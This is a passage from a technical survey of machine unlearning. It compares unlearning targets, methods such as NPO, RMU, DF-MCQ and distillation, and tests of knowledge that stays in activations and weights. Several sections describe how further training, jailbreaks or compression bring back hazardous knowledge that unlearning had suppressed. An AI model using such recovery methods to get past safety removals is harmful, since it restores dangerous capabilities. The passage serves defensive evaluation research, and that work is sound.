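Yoon and colleagues allow any reasonable measure of distance from the retrained model, and the choice matters here. The table shows five distances for the same example. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and its maximum is 1. The last row rescales the probabilities of the eight professions to add up to 1, which turns the sentence into a multiple-choice question.

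| Distance from the retrained model | Original model | Fully flattened model |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence over the whole vocabulary | 2.2 | 10.1 |
| Total variation | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Difference in entropy | 1.3 | 10.1 |
| Difference in the probability of "engineer" | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| KL divergence among the eight professions | 2.2 | 0.37 |

The original model is closer on the first three distances, and the flattened model is closer on the last two, which both leave out the 128,248 tokens that flattening damages. Someone who cares only whether the model reveals the word "engineer" can reasonably use the fourth row. A developer who claims that the model behaves as if it had never seen the data needs a distance that covers everything the model might output, since users read the whole sentence.

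The last row also suggests a better target. A model that gave each of the eight professions a probability of 1/8 would have a divergence of only 0.37 from the retrained model, even when measured over the whole vocabulary. Flattening therefore fails in this example mainly because it spreads the probability over too wide a range. Narrowing the range requires a list of plausible answers, though, and still gives the wrong result if another document in the retain set names the father's profession.

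### The case against the retrained model as the goal

Yuan and colleagues argue for the uniform target partly on the grounds that nobody can build the retrained version of a large model, so nobody can use it as a target or compare results with it. Yoon and colleagues accept this difficulty but reply that it doesn't change what a claim of unlearning means. A developer who can't retrain can either name a substitute for the retrained model and defend it, or describe the work as preventing disclosure.

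A method can also train toward a substitute for the retrained model's predictions. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) runs the original model on held-out examples, which weren't used in training, and trains the model to give similar predictions on the forget examples. The original model still carries the influence of the forget set, but the targets come only from its predictions on other inputs. So the uniform distribution isn't the only possible target when no retrained model is available. The substitute is imperfect, because predictions on unseen inputs in general don't show what the retained data support about a particular forget example.

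A more theoretical objection is that matching a retrained model may not be a well-defined goal for today's models, which developers train in stages on different kinds of data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) considers "local" methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. The result of such a method depends on the order of the model's training stages, so a method that ignores this order can't match the retrained model in every case. The paper therefore calls retrain equivalence an "ill-posed target" for local methods.

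This result limits the methods more than the goal, because a retrained model is still well defined once someone specifies the data, the training stages and their order. Most of the methods in the preceding sections also use retain data, so the result doesn't apply to them directly. It does favour flattening in one respect, since the uniform distribution doesn't depend on the training history and a developer who has lost that history can still check whether the model has reached the target.

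Training involves chance, so a single retrained model is a poor standard, but a collection of them is still usable. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), for example, compares altered image classifiers with a population of retrained ones.

#### Invented answers and leaked ones

Yuan and colleagues also object that TOFU's retrained model invents answers, and they prefer a model that avoids the subject or admits ignorance. Yoon and colleagues see invented answers as an expected result of removing evidence, and hold that unlearning was never meant to guarantee truthfulness. A developer who wants both could remove the data first and then train the model to decline when it lacks an answer. The objection also supports refusal better than it supports flattening, since strings of random characters are not an admission of ignorance either.

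In a more direct challenge, Yuan and colleagues ran NPO for ten passes over TOFU's smallest forget set, which has 40 questions, and tracked forget quality, which measures how closely a model resembles the retrained one. It peaked at a near-perfect 0.92 after the ninth pass. Yet for 11 of the 40 questions (27.5 per cent), a separate language model judged that the true answer still followed from the NPO model's output. The outputs also contained 42 per cent of the true answers' wording in order. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a high forget quality can hide insufficient unlearning.

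The wording overlap doesn't support this conclusion, because the retrained model's overlap is 41 per cent, though on a larger forget set. The 27.5 per cent is harder to interpret without the same figure for the retrained model. If the retrained model's answers implied the truth as often, NPO would have leaked nothing extra. This is possible, because up to 26 per cent of the retrained model's answers on the larger set were not hallucinations, although some of those may have been vague rather than right. If the retrained model's figure were near zero, forget quality would have failed to detect a real leak. That would be a fault in the score, which uses only probabilities, and a reason to compare the two models more thoroughly.

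#### When stopping disclosure is enough

The best argument for an uninformative model is that in many deployments the harm comes from users reading something they shouldn't, which retraining may not prevent. When a person's home address appears on two websites, retraining the model without one of them does little for her if the model still gives the address from the other. A model that outputs noise or declines to answer when asked for the address keeps it from users.

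Yoon and colleagues agree that non-disclosure is often all that anyone needs, and they don't rank it below deletion, but they object to calling both by the same name. Deletion starts from a list of documents, and a model retrained without them defines the correct behavior on every prompt. Someone has to decide how far a non-disclosure policy extends, because no training set determines its scope. A request to forget Stephen King might cover his life, his books, quotations from them, or films based on them. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital.

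The goal should probably depend on the complaint. A publisher that objects to a company training on its books without a licence has reason to want the model that retraining without those books would produce, including the loss of any skill they supplied. Someone who wants information to stay private has reason to want the model to be uninformative about it, wherever the model learned it. But making a model uninformative on a fixed set of prompts is weaker protection than it sounds if the knowledge is still in the weights and another prompt or a little further training can bring it out.

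### "Obfuscation" with the opposite meaning

Yoon and colleagues use "obfuscation" for methods that leave a model confused, including both flattening and distortion. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, use the word in almost the opposite way. They consider a fact lost if the model is highly uncertain about it, but only hidden if the model gives a wrong answer.

Sun and colleagues picture a model's knowledge as a graph in which each fact links a subject to an object through a relation. For example, the relation "born in" links the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach to the village of Rantzau. Overwriting methods train the model on false statements, such as that he was born in Berlin. This adds a link to Berlin but leaves the link to Rantzau in place. The model may then say Berlin when asked an open question, but still pick Rantzau from a list that leaves out the false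 answers it has learned. Sun and colleagues regard overwriting as adding knowledge, and they count NPO as an early form of it because NPO makes false statements more probable relative to the true one.

Their definition of unlearning uses entropy. Let $Y$ range over the possible answers to a question about subject $X$ and relation $R$, let $D$ be the training data, and let $F$ be the fact to remove. A method has unlearned the fact if

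$$H(Y \mid X, R;\, D) \approx H(Y \mid X, R;\, D \setminus F),$$

where the left side is the altered model's uncertainty and the right side is the uncertainty of a model trained without the fact. Overwriting moves probability from the true answer to a limited number of false ones, so Sun and colleagues expect its entropy to stay below the right-hand side. They add a second sign of success. A well-behaved chat model says so when it doesn't know something, so after real unlearning the most likely reply should be a refusal.

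The two groups therefore disagree less than their terms suggest, since both define unlearning by reference to training without the data. Sun and colleagues are also right that a confident false answer differs from what a retrained model would give. In the worked example, suppose overwriting raises the probability of "judge" to 0.93 and leaves every other profession at 0.01. The retrained model's divergence from this overwritten model is 2.9, compared with 2.2 from the original model and 10.1 from the fully flattened model, which is far more uncertain than the overwritten one.

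Equal entropy is too weak a condition because two predictions can be equally uncertain but favour different answers. Suppose training flattens the original model's prediction until "engineer", the true answer, has a probability of 0.48 and each of the other seven professions has 0.074. The entropy is then 1.70, the same as the retrained model's, so the model meets the definition. But it is still three times as likely as the retrained model to output "engineer", and it ranks that answer first.

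### Flattening the choice between answers

Sun and colleagues designed DF-MCQ (distribution flattening with multiple-choice questions) to put their view into practice. Much as the worked example suggests, it flattens probability over a short list of options instead of the whole vocabulary.

The method begins by having the model write 20 passages about the person it is to forget. A language model turns these into 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions. Nobody has to mark the correct options, since training treats all of them alike. For each question $x$, the forget loss is

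$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(c \mid x)\,\|\,U\big),$$

where $c$ is the letter of an option and $U$ gives every letter the same probability. A retain loss keeps the model's answers close to the original ones on similar questions about 100 celebrities. Training uses LoRA and takes about 15 minutes on one graphics card for two people.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ten people from Wikipedia, two at a time. They compared it with WHP+, an overwriting method in which a teacher model writes passages about unrelated people and the target's name then replaces theirs. The table shows results on open questions and on questions with five options. All figures are percentages except the entropies, whose maximum is $\ln 5$, or 1.61.

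| Measure | Original | Overwriting | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions refused | 0.0 | 9.2 | 92.7 |
| Wording shared with the true answers | 53.0 | 21.0 | 10.7 |
| Accuracy with five options | 74.3 | 36.7 | 18.9 |
| Entropy with five options | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| Accuracy with five options on related facts the model should keep | 76.7 | 73.1 | 63.2 |

Overwriting fails in the way the graph picture predicts. On multiple-choice questions, the overwritten model still chooses the right answer well above the guessing rate of 20 per cent. On one pair of people it scored 71.8 per cent, higher than the original model's 48.7. Overwriting also introduced false facts about other things. When asked where Rantzau is, the overwritten model placed the village in the state of New York, whereas the DF-MCQ model correctly placed it in Schleswig-Holstein.

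A model trained with DF-MCQ performs at the level of guessing, and it refuses open questions even though the loss contains no refusals. Sun and colleagues think this happens because deleting the knowledge is the easiest way to make every option equally likely. It could equally be that the training makes the name look unfamiliar, so the model declines as it does for any unknown name. DF-MCQ also lowered accuracy on related facts by 13.5 points, compared with 3.6 for overwriting.

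#### Statements that are true or false

In another test, the models had to answer yes or no to questions such as whether Wattenbach was born in Rantzau. The table shows the share of questions they answered with yes, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Statement in the question | Number | Original | Overwriting | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 23 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 77.6 |
| False, and used in the overwriting passages | 291 | 30.4 | 100.0 | 58.1 |
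| False, and not used in them | 231 | 47.7 | 100.0 | 65.5 |

The overwritten model answers yes to every statement about the target, so its answers don't help anyone tell which are true. Sun and colleagues nevertheless count its 100 per cent on true statements as a failure to forget. Only someone who could read the model's probabilities might learn a little, because it gives yes a slightly higher probability when the statement is true. The DF-MCQ model answers yes 12 to 20 percentage points more often to true statements than to false ones, so its answers may still carry some information.

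That gap could be partly noise, since the standard error with 23 true statements is roughly 10 points. In a second set of false statements, the yes-rate was 74.5 per cent for those drawn from the wrong options in DF-MCQ's own training questions and 69.4 per cent for those from elsewhere, much closer to the 77.6 per cent for true statements. The knowledge may well be gone from these answers, but 23 statements are too few to show that.

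#### What the results leave open

The definition refers to a model trained without the fact, but Sun and colleagues never compared DF-MCQ with such a model, and the two may differ. The name Wilhelm Wattenbach suggests a German, so a model trained without any text about him would probably still give Berlin a higher probability than New York as his birthplace. Sun and colleagues acknowledge such clues, but the DF-MCQ model's average entropy was 1.61 for all five pairs of people, so the clues could have had almost no effect on its predictions. Those predictions therefore seem less certain than they would be if the model had been trained without the facts.

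Refusal is also doubtful evidence of removal. As TOFU's retrained model illustrates, whether a model admits ignorance depends on its fine-tuning, so the same loss of knowledge can lead one model to refuse and another to invent an answer. Sun and colleagues also adjusted the learning rate until the model refused to write about the target. The 92.7 per cent figure therefore shows that flattening can produce refusals when someone tunes it to, but it doesn't show that removal leads to refusals.

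High entropy on its own proves even less. Suppose a model gives five options the logits 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, where the first option is correct. The softmax gives that option a probability of 0.93, and the entropy is 0.34. Now divide every logit by 100:

$$(0.04,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0) \;\rightarrow\; (0.206,\ 0.198,\ 0.198,\ 0.198,\ 0.198).$$

Dividing the logits by 100 raises the entropy to 1.6093, which matches the maximum of 1.6094 to two decimal places. The correct option still ranks first, and multiplying the logits by 100 restores the original confidence. DF-MCQ did not just scale the logits this way, since its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The entropy adds little to that evidence.

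Sun and colleagues concede that no clear boundary separates unlearning from obfuscation. They suggest that overwriting with enough false facts would spread the probability so widely that dropping the true fact would be easier than memorising all the false ones. On this account, the two kinds of method differ only in how widely they spread the probability across answers. The retained data alone would determine where a retrained model falls on that scale.

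### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) propose a third set of definitions in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. They argue that researchers use "unlearning" for two different tasks. They use "untraining" for matching a model trained on $D \setminus F$, the task for which Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning". They keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour when the forget set contains only some examples of it. The reference for unlearning is then a model trained on $D \setminus F^{\text{full}}$, where $F^{\text{full}}$ is every training example of the concept.

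Suppose a classifier trains on many circles and a few stars, and the forget set contains two circles and a star. After untraining, the classifier still recognises the two circles, because the remaining circles are enough to learn from, but it may fail on the star. After unlearning circles and stars, it does no better on either shape than a model that never trained on that shape.

Untraining removes only what the forget set added. Triantafillou and colleagues measure this for a single example with a memorisation score, which is the probability that a model answers correctly after training with the example minus the probability after training without it. Applied to the whole forget set in the worked example, the score is $0.93 - 0.15 = 0.78$. Untraining should remove this 0.78 and leave the 0.15 that comes from general knowledge about fathers, whereas flattening removes nearly all of the 0.93.

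This second reference partly meets the demand for non-disclosure. If a home address appears on two websites, both pages belong to $F^{\text{full}}$, so a model that has unlearned the address can't repeat it from the second page. But this reference doesn't justify the uniform target, because the retrained model in the worked example already had no information about the author and still predicted that her father had a profession.

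Researchers haven't settled on any of these vocabularies. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (September 2026) still uses "unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, and treats the retrained model as its "golden reference point". Yoon and colleagues would accept qualified terms such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" if each implies a particular guarantee. Triantafillou and colleagues think labels such as "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning" are too loose, because they can refer to either a method's input or its output.

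Removing hazardous knowledge is the hardest case to fit under the new definition, although Triantafillou and colleagues class it as unlearning. Nobody can list every document that helps a model attack a computer network, and the forget texts may not have been in the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude general abilities that arise from many different examples, because no natural subset of the data corresponds to them. Programming skill, which is part of what makes a model useful to a hacker, is probably one of these abilities. There may be no retrained model to match for such an ability, even in principle, and a developer who wants to remove it has to specify the desired behaviour directly.

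## What knowledge remains inside the model

A model that gives no useful answers about a subject may still have knowledge of it. A fact can be missing from the model's outputs, its activations or its weights, and each requires different evidence to show.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What a retrained model adds |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't output the fact | Many differently worded prompts fail to draw it out | How often a model gives the fact without having seen it |
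| The activations don't carry the fact | A simple classifier trained on them (a probe) can't recover it | How well a probe does on a model that never saw the data |
| The weights don't hold the fact | Further training doesn't bring it back unusually easily | How quickly a model learns the fact for the first time |

A model's activations can carry information about the chosen inputs even when its outputs reveal none. *Erased, but Not Gone* gives a short proof of this for classifiers. Let $W$ be the matrix that turns the last activation into logits, and let $z$ be a nonzero vector with $Wz = 0$. Adding $z$ to the last activation of every image the model is meant to forget leaves all the outputs unchanged but marks those images in the activations. A network that sorts images into ten classes from 512 activations has at least 502 linearly independent choices of $z$. A language model's final matrix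 has far more rows than columns, so there is probably no such $z$, but its later layers can still discard information that earlier ones carry.

Knowledge can remain in a model's weights even when probes recover little of it from the activations. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give RMU as an example, where jailbreaks still get answers. This is possible because a prompt that doesn't trigger RMU's distortion of the activations can still use the unchanged later layers.

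### Activations compared with those of retrained networks

*Erased, but Not Gone* tests seven methods on image classifiers. In the main experiment, the class to forget is aeroplanes, from CIFAR-10. The researchers trained ten networks on the other nine classes, each from a different random start, and kept another retrained network as a control. Training the ten took about an hour in total on one graphics card.

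A probe tested whether each network could still tell aeroplanes from the other classes. The probe was a new last layer, trained with the correct labels for all ten classes while the rest of the network stayed frozen. The table shows how often it recognised aeroplanes. The last column compares each network's activations on aeroplanes with those of the ten retrained networks. "Random labels" is the method from *Amnesiac Machine Learning*. UNSIR damages the network with artificial noise and then repairs it. The two POUR methods operate on activations.

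| Network | Accuracy on aeroplanes (%) | Accuracy on other classes (%) | Probe accuracy on aeroplanes (%) | Similarity to retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 0.58 |
| Retrained control | 0.0 | 98.7 | 45.1 | 0.80 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 99.0 | 46.0 | 0.52 |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6 | 84.3 | 49.4 | 0.44 |
| UNSIR | 0.0 | 27.6 | 54.2 | 0.02 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 97.9 | 74.7 | 0.09 |
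| SSD | 0.0 | 97.4 | 70.2 | 0.60 |
| POUR-P | 0.0 | 98.4 | 83.4 | 0.63 |
| POUR-D | 0.0 | 96.9 | 70.2 | 0.63 |

The baseline for a probe is its accuracy on the retrained network, not zero. That network never saw an aeroplane in training, but the features it learned from birds and ships are enough for the new layer to recognise 45 per cent of aeroplanes. Only accuracy above 45 per cent is evidence that a model has retained knowledge of aeroplanes. The probe's accuracy is well above that for random labels, SSD and both POUR methods, although without the new layer all of them have an accuracy of almost exactly zero on aeroplanes.

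The similarity score is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be two networks' activations on the same images, after subtracting the averages. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\langle XX^{\top},\ YY^{\top}\rangle}{\|XX^{\top}\|\,\|YY^{\top}\|}.$$

The matrix $XX^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every pair of rows, so it shows which images have similar activations in a network. CKA is 1 if the similarities between images follow the same pattern in both networks, even when the individual activations are very different.

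Retrained networks score between about 0.78 and 0.84 when compared with one another on aeroplanes, and all seven methods fall below this range. But a low score doesn't show that knowledge survived. UNSIR scores lowest because it wrecked the network. SCRUB scores lower than the original network, so by this measure it moved away from retraining, although its probe accuracy nearly matches the control's. Random labels, the forerunner of flattening, score only 0.09, although the rest of the network still works well.

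The researchers also compared the directions in which retraining and unlearning shift the average activation for each class of images. On aeroplanes, the directions are similar, with cosines between 0.70 and 0.93. On the retained images, the cosine is 0.54 for the control but about −0.3 for SCRUB, Boundary Shrink and SSD, and SCRUB's shift is more than four times as long as retraining's. SCRUB's accuracy on those images is 99 per cent, so measuring accuracy alone would not detect this damage.

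For the POUR methods, the mismatch on aeroplanes lies mostly along the line from the original activations to the retrained ones. It is larger along that line than along random directions or the directions that separate one retrained network from another. The evidence for this pattern is weaker for the other methods.

The researchers resampled their ten retrained networks 10,000 times to check whether chance differences between training runs could explain the results. They counted a method as inconsistent with retraining if it fell outside the networks' range in at least 95 per cent of the resamples. Every method failed all six measures except POUR-P, which failed four and was inconclusive on two. The control passed five and was inconclusive on one. Passing all six would not have proved deletion, because a network could retain traces that none of the measures detects.

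*Erased, but Not Gone* recommends judging a method both by its outputs and by whether its internal changes resemble those of retraining, and designing methods with both in mind. It doesn't propose a new algorithm. The same mismatch appeared on larger image collections and in a vision transformer, though the researchers had only one retrained network for comparison. They did not test language models. When the forget set comes from fine-tuning data, as in TOFU, they suggest repeating only the fine-tuning to get a reference model. They have no practical reference for pretraining data.

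### What two language models' activations have in common

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, look inside language models, including ones altered with RMU. They ask what a model's activations reveal about whether a text belongs to the forget set. Let $Y$ be the answer, yes or no, and let $B$ and $U$ be the original and altered models' activations on the text. The mutual information $I(Y;B)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $B$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. It splits into two parts, and so does $I(Y;U)$:

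$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{lost}} + I_{\text{shared}}, \qquad I(Y;U) = I_{\text{new}} + I_{\text{shared}}.$$

The shared part is the information about $Y$ that both models' activations carry. Goel and colleagues call it residual knowledge. To estimate it, they train one probe on each model's last layer and push the two probes to agree. The estimate is the entropy of $Y$ minus the probes' average loss, which is a lower bound because better probes might extract more.

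The table gives the results, in bits, for Llama (eight billion weights) on TOFU. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, and SimNPO is a variant of NPO.

| Model | Lost | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retrained model | – | 0.002 |

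If half the texts come from the forget set, a probe that is always 86 per cent confident and right 86 per cent of the time extracts about 0.41 bits. The corresponding accuracy is about two-thirds for RMU and 53 per cent for the retrained model. RMU also had the least shared information in Gemma and Qwen. Goel and colleagues didn't test flattening.

The exact numbers may be unreliable. All the methods start from the same original model, so the lost and shared parts should always add up to the same $I(Y;B)$. They add up to 0.63 for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU, so at least some of the estimates must be far off. The shared part also includes any sign of membership found in both models, even if it is in the altered model only because unlearning changed how that model processes those texts. Recognising a text as part of the forget set is also different from knowing the facts in it.

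Goel and colleagues find that models with more shared information are easier to restore. The correlation between shared information and the success of attacks that train the model further is between 0.60 and 0.71, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard membership test.

They also use the two probes to decide when a model should decline to answer. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities the probes assign to membership in the forget set, the risk score is

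$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p_1 + p_2)\,(1 - |p_1 - p_2|).$$

The score is high only when both probes are confident. For a question about one invented author, probabilities of 0.92 and 0.85 give a score of 0.82. For another, 0.95 and 0.17 give 0.12, because the altered model no longer shows the sign. Declining high-risk questions raised RMU's forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83 and lowered utility from 0.51 to 0.49. But computing $p_1$ requires the original model's activations, so a company that answered a deletion request this way would have to keep running the original model, which still contains the data.

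### Testing whether the weights still hold the facts

RMU's low score concerns only activations. In 2024, Deeb and Roger designed a test for the weights, based on what would have happened if a fact had been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, and the model had trained on that, the weights after unlearning should be no different apart from chance. With $Y$ as the answer and $\theta'$ as the altered weights, removal means

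$$I(\theta'; Y) = 0.$$

A retrained model meets this condition only if the retain set gives no clue to the answer, so Deeb and Roger restrict the definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn a set of facts, trained the altered model on most of them again, and measured its accuracy on the rest. The facts are unrelated, so training on some doesn't teach the model the others, and any accuracy that returns on the rest must come from information already in the weights. The recovery rate is the altered model's accuracy after this training divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training.

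Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mostly on Llama-3-8B. On datasets of facts from pretraining, such as the years of historical events and a version of the WMDP questions with overlaps removed, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for all three methods in models that had lost no more than 5 per cent of their accuracy on retained questions. Much of the knowledge also came back when they dropped this limit and let unlearning damage the models far more, so the retain term can't be the main obstacle to removal. Fang and colleagues suggest that methods which update every weight may change only the model's responses, but RMU updates just three layers and did no better than the other two methods.

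The results differed for invented birthdays that the model had learned in a short fine-tuning run. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the other two methods' rates were below 35 per cent. A model that never trained on the birthdays reached at most 31.2 per cent accuracy after the same treatment, so those two methods may have left little or nothing to recover. TOFU and MUSE also use fine-tuned facts, so success on them may be weak evidence about removing knowledge from pretraining.

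Even if the test recovers nothing, the knowledge may still be in the model. Deeb and Roger checked the test on a model that they knew still contained the birthdays, because they had trained the birthdays into the first half of its layers and applied unlearning only to the second half. Unlearning had lowered accuracy to 35 per cent, and the test raised it to 83 per cent. But they expect the test to miss knowledge if an unlearning method hides each fact in a different part of the model.

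### Neurons that suppress an answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the reason that knowledge returns. They score how much each neuron, meaning one number $h$ in an activation, contributes to the probability $P$ of the correct answer:

$$A = h\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial h}.$$

A neuron's score is positive if it supports the answer and negative if it suppresses the answer. Suppose one neuron scores 0.40 before unlearning and 0.35 after it, while another goes from 0 to −0.35. The answer becomes much less likely, but the neuron that supports it has hardly changed. Later training that disturbs the second neuron could bring the answer back.

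Yang and colleagues found this pattern with most of the methods they tried, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. They did not test flattening. Suppression grew by more than support shrank. All scores tend to shrink as the answer becomes less likely, because $\partial P/\partial h$ equals $P$ times the derivative of $\ln P$. This bias would make hidden knowledge look erased, so the growth in suppression is more convincing.

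Yang and colleagues found another sign of remaining knowledge in a model altered with gradient difference. When they read predictions from some of its later layers, the predictions favoured a wrong answer over the right one about 80 per cent of the time. A model without the fact would be right about half the time, so the altered model still carries information about which answer is right.

The paper's method, SSIUU, extends gradient difference with a penalty for any change in the negative scores between training steps. The model then has to reduce support for the answer instead of learning to suppress it. The table shows the percentage of the true answers' wording that Llama-3.2 (three billion weights) reproduced on TOFU. The last column gives the percentage after further training on a tenth of the forget set, measured on the other nine tenths.

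| Method | After unlearning | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19.5 | 48.7 |
| Gradient difference | 19.3 | 45.4 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 19.6 | 87.4 |
| RMU | 14.0 | 88.0 |
| SSIUU | 17.8 | 31.8 |

The original model scored 90.4, so RMU and DPO regained nearly everything. The two gradient methods are harder to judge because Yang and colleagues included no retrained model. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, TOFU's retrained model scored 41 without any further training. Gradient difference's score of 45.4 may therefore reflect little recovered knowledge, and its earlier score of 19.3 was probably the result of over-forgetting.

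Models treated with RMU recovered far more here than those treated with gradient ascent. This also conflicts with the audit by Goel and colleagues, in which RMU had the least shared information and gradient ascent the most. The models and settings differ, but RMU's high recovery agrees with Deeb and Roger's results on birthdays, and one would expect it from a method that disrupts activations and leaves most weights unchanged.

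Yang and colleagues also report that training on harmless instructions can restore knowledge, but their evidence is weak. On three-option questions about celebrities, they tested only questions the altered model had got wrong, so its accuracy started at zero and guessing again would raise it to 33 per cent. After the harmless training, no method exceeded that level on Llama. On Qwen, gradient ascent reached 64 per cent, which is more than guessing can explain.

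### Relearning speed as evidence

Further training often restores knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove, and compressing the model can do so too. But a model can also learn a fact it never knew, so relearning alone doesn't show that the knowledge remained. Deeb and Roger criticise earlier work on relearning speed for lacking a reliable baseline, since nobody can say how many training steps would indicate hidden knowledge. A model retrained without the unwanted data provides that baseline. If both models get the same further training on the same data and the altered model learns faster, it must have started with something useful that the retrained model lacked.

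*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows this under unusually controlled conditions. The researchers trained one small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second on the English alone. The second model is what retraining without the Korean data would produce. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's predictions on both languages, until the KL divergence between the two models' predictions was close to zero.

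Judged by its outputs, the formerly bilingual model had unlearned Korean almost perfectly. Yet when Lee and colleagues trained it and the English-only model on Korean, it learned much faster. They also trained a new network with random weights to match the same predictions, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The new network and the formerly bilingual model had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights. An experiment on forgetting multiplication and division gave the same result. A method could therefore match a retrained model's outputs exactly and still leave knowledge in the weights. This also applies to methods with an uninformative target.

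Relearning speed can also be a misleading measure of what a network retains. *Erased, but Not Gone* showed networks five aeroplanes and counted the passes through the data they needed to recognise 90 per cent of unseen ones. Seven of ten retrained networks reached that level, in 44 to 48 passes. SSD's networks took 25 to 35, and POUR-D's took 15 or 16 in the two runs out of three that succeeded. Both groups also stayed more accurate on the other classes than the retrained networks did, which is good evidence that they had retained information about aeroplanes. SCRUB needed only four or five passes, but its accuracy on everything else fell to zero, so it may have learned to call every image an aeroplane. The random-label networks never reached 90 per cent, although the probe could recognise three-quarters of the aeroplanes from their activations. A network can therefore relearn slowly while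 still holding readable information, and some methods slow down fine-tuning on purpose.

### Distilling into a fresh network

Lee and colleagues turned the slow-learning student into a remedy. Distillation means training one network, the student, to match another's predictions. A student with random weights receives only what the teacher's outputs reveal, so if the teacher's outputs contain nothing about a subject, there is nothing for the student to learn. Their procedure has two steps:

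1. Suppress the unwanted knowledge in the original model with an ordinary unlearning method.
2. Train a new network of the same design, starting from random weights, to match the suppressed model's predictions on unlabelled training text.

The study tried gradient difference, maximum-entropy training and RMU for the first step, so it is one of the few tests of residual knowledge to cover both flattening and distortion. Models altered with any of the three relearned the lost skill quickly without the second step but much more slowly with it, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

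RMU worked less well than flattening on arithmetic. Before distillation, the flattened model still solved 80 per cent of additions and subtractions and only 1.3 per cent of multiplications and divisions, compared with 62 and 6.8 per cent for RMU. The student can only be as good as its teacher, and it may also learn any slight preference for the right answer that remains in the teacher's predictions.

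The student also copies the teacher's uninformative outputs. A student of a flattened model learns to spread its probability evenly on Korean text, which a model trained only on English would not do. Distillation therefore brings the knowledge in the student's weights closer to that of a retrained model, but does not do the same for its behaviour on forget prompts.

The main drawback is that training a new network from random weights costs about as much as the retraining it is meant to avoid. Lee and colleagues reduce the cost by damaging the suppressed model instead of discarding it. The student starts from

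$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. With $\alpha = 0$ the student is the suppressed model itself, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is a new random network. Values in between leave some of the old weights in place, so distillation has less to repair but more of the unwanted knowledge may survive.

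At its strongest setting, this version resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. It also made unlearning on WMDP harder to reverse. For a large model, 60 per cent of a training run is still far too much computation for each deletion request. The method reduces labelling even more, because someone has to identify only about 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data as unwanted, whereas filtering requires checking all of it. Developers who already distil their large models into cheaper ones need only add the suppression step beforehand, which takes little extra computation.

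## How an altered model can be recognised

Even when a model has lost all knowledge of a person, an observer can still detect that the person was removed. Suppose the observer asks a flattened model for the birthplaces of a thousand people and records the entropy of each prediction. Judging by the measurements of Xu and colleagues, the entropy might be around 1.4 for well-known people and around 4 for people the model never learned about. If the entropy for one name is 11, the observer can rule out that the model simply never learned about that person. A developer probably trained the model to fail on this name, which suggests that the person was in the training data and perhaps asked to be taken out.

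The harm from recognising an altered model depends on what was removed. In *MUSE*, Lee and colleagues describe a patient whose records a developer removes from a medical model. Anyone who can tell that the records were once there can link the patient to the disease. A developer who removes hazardous knowledge may announce the removal, so there is less to hide.

### The Streisand effect

A forgetting method can make the forgotten examples more noticeable. Researchers first noticed this problem in image classifiers. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) called it the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

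Golatkar and colleagues define forgetting in terms of what an attacker could compute from the weights. They call any such computation $f$ a readout function. The error rate on the forget set is one example, and the entropy of the outputs is another. Slightly simplified, a method with final weights $\theta'$ succeeds for $f$ if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(f(\theta'))\,\|\,P(f(\theta_R))\big) = 0,$$

where $\theta_R$ are the weights of a retrained network. Anyone can guess that a deleted photograph of a face showed two eyes, so the definition counts only what the attacker learns beyond what the retain set already supplies.

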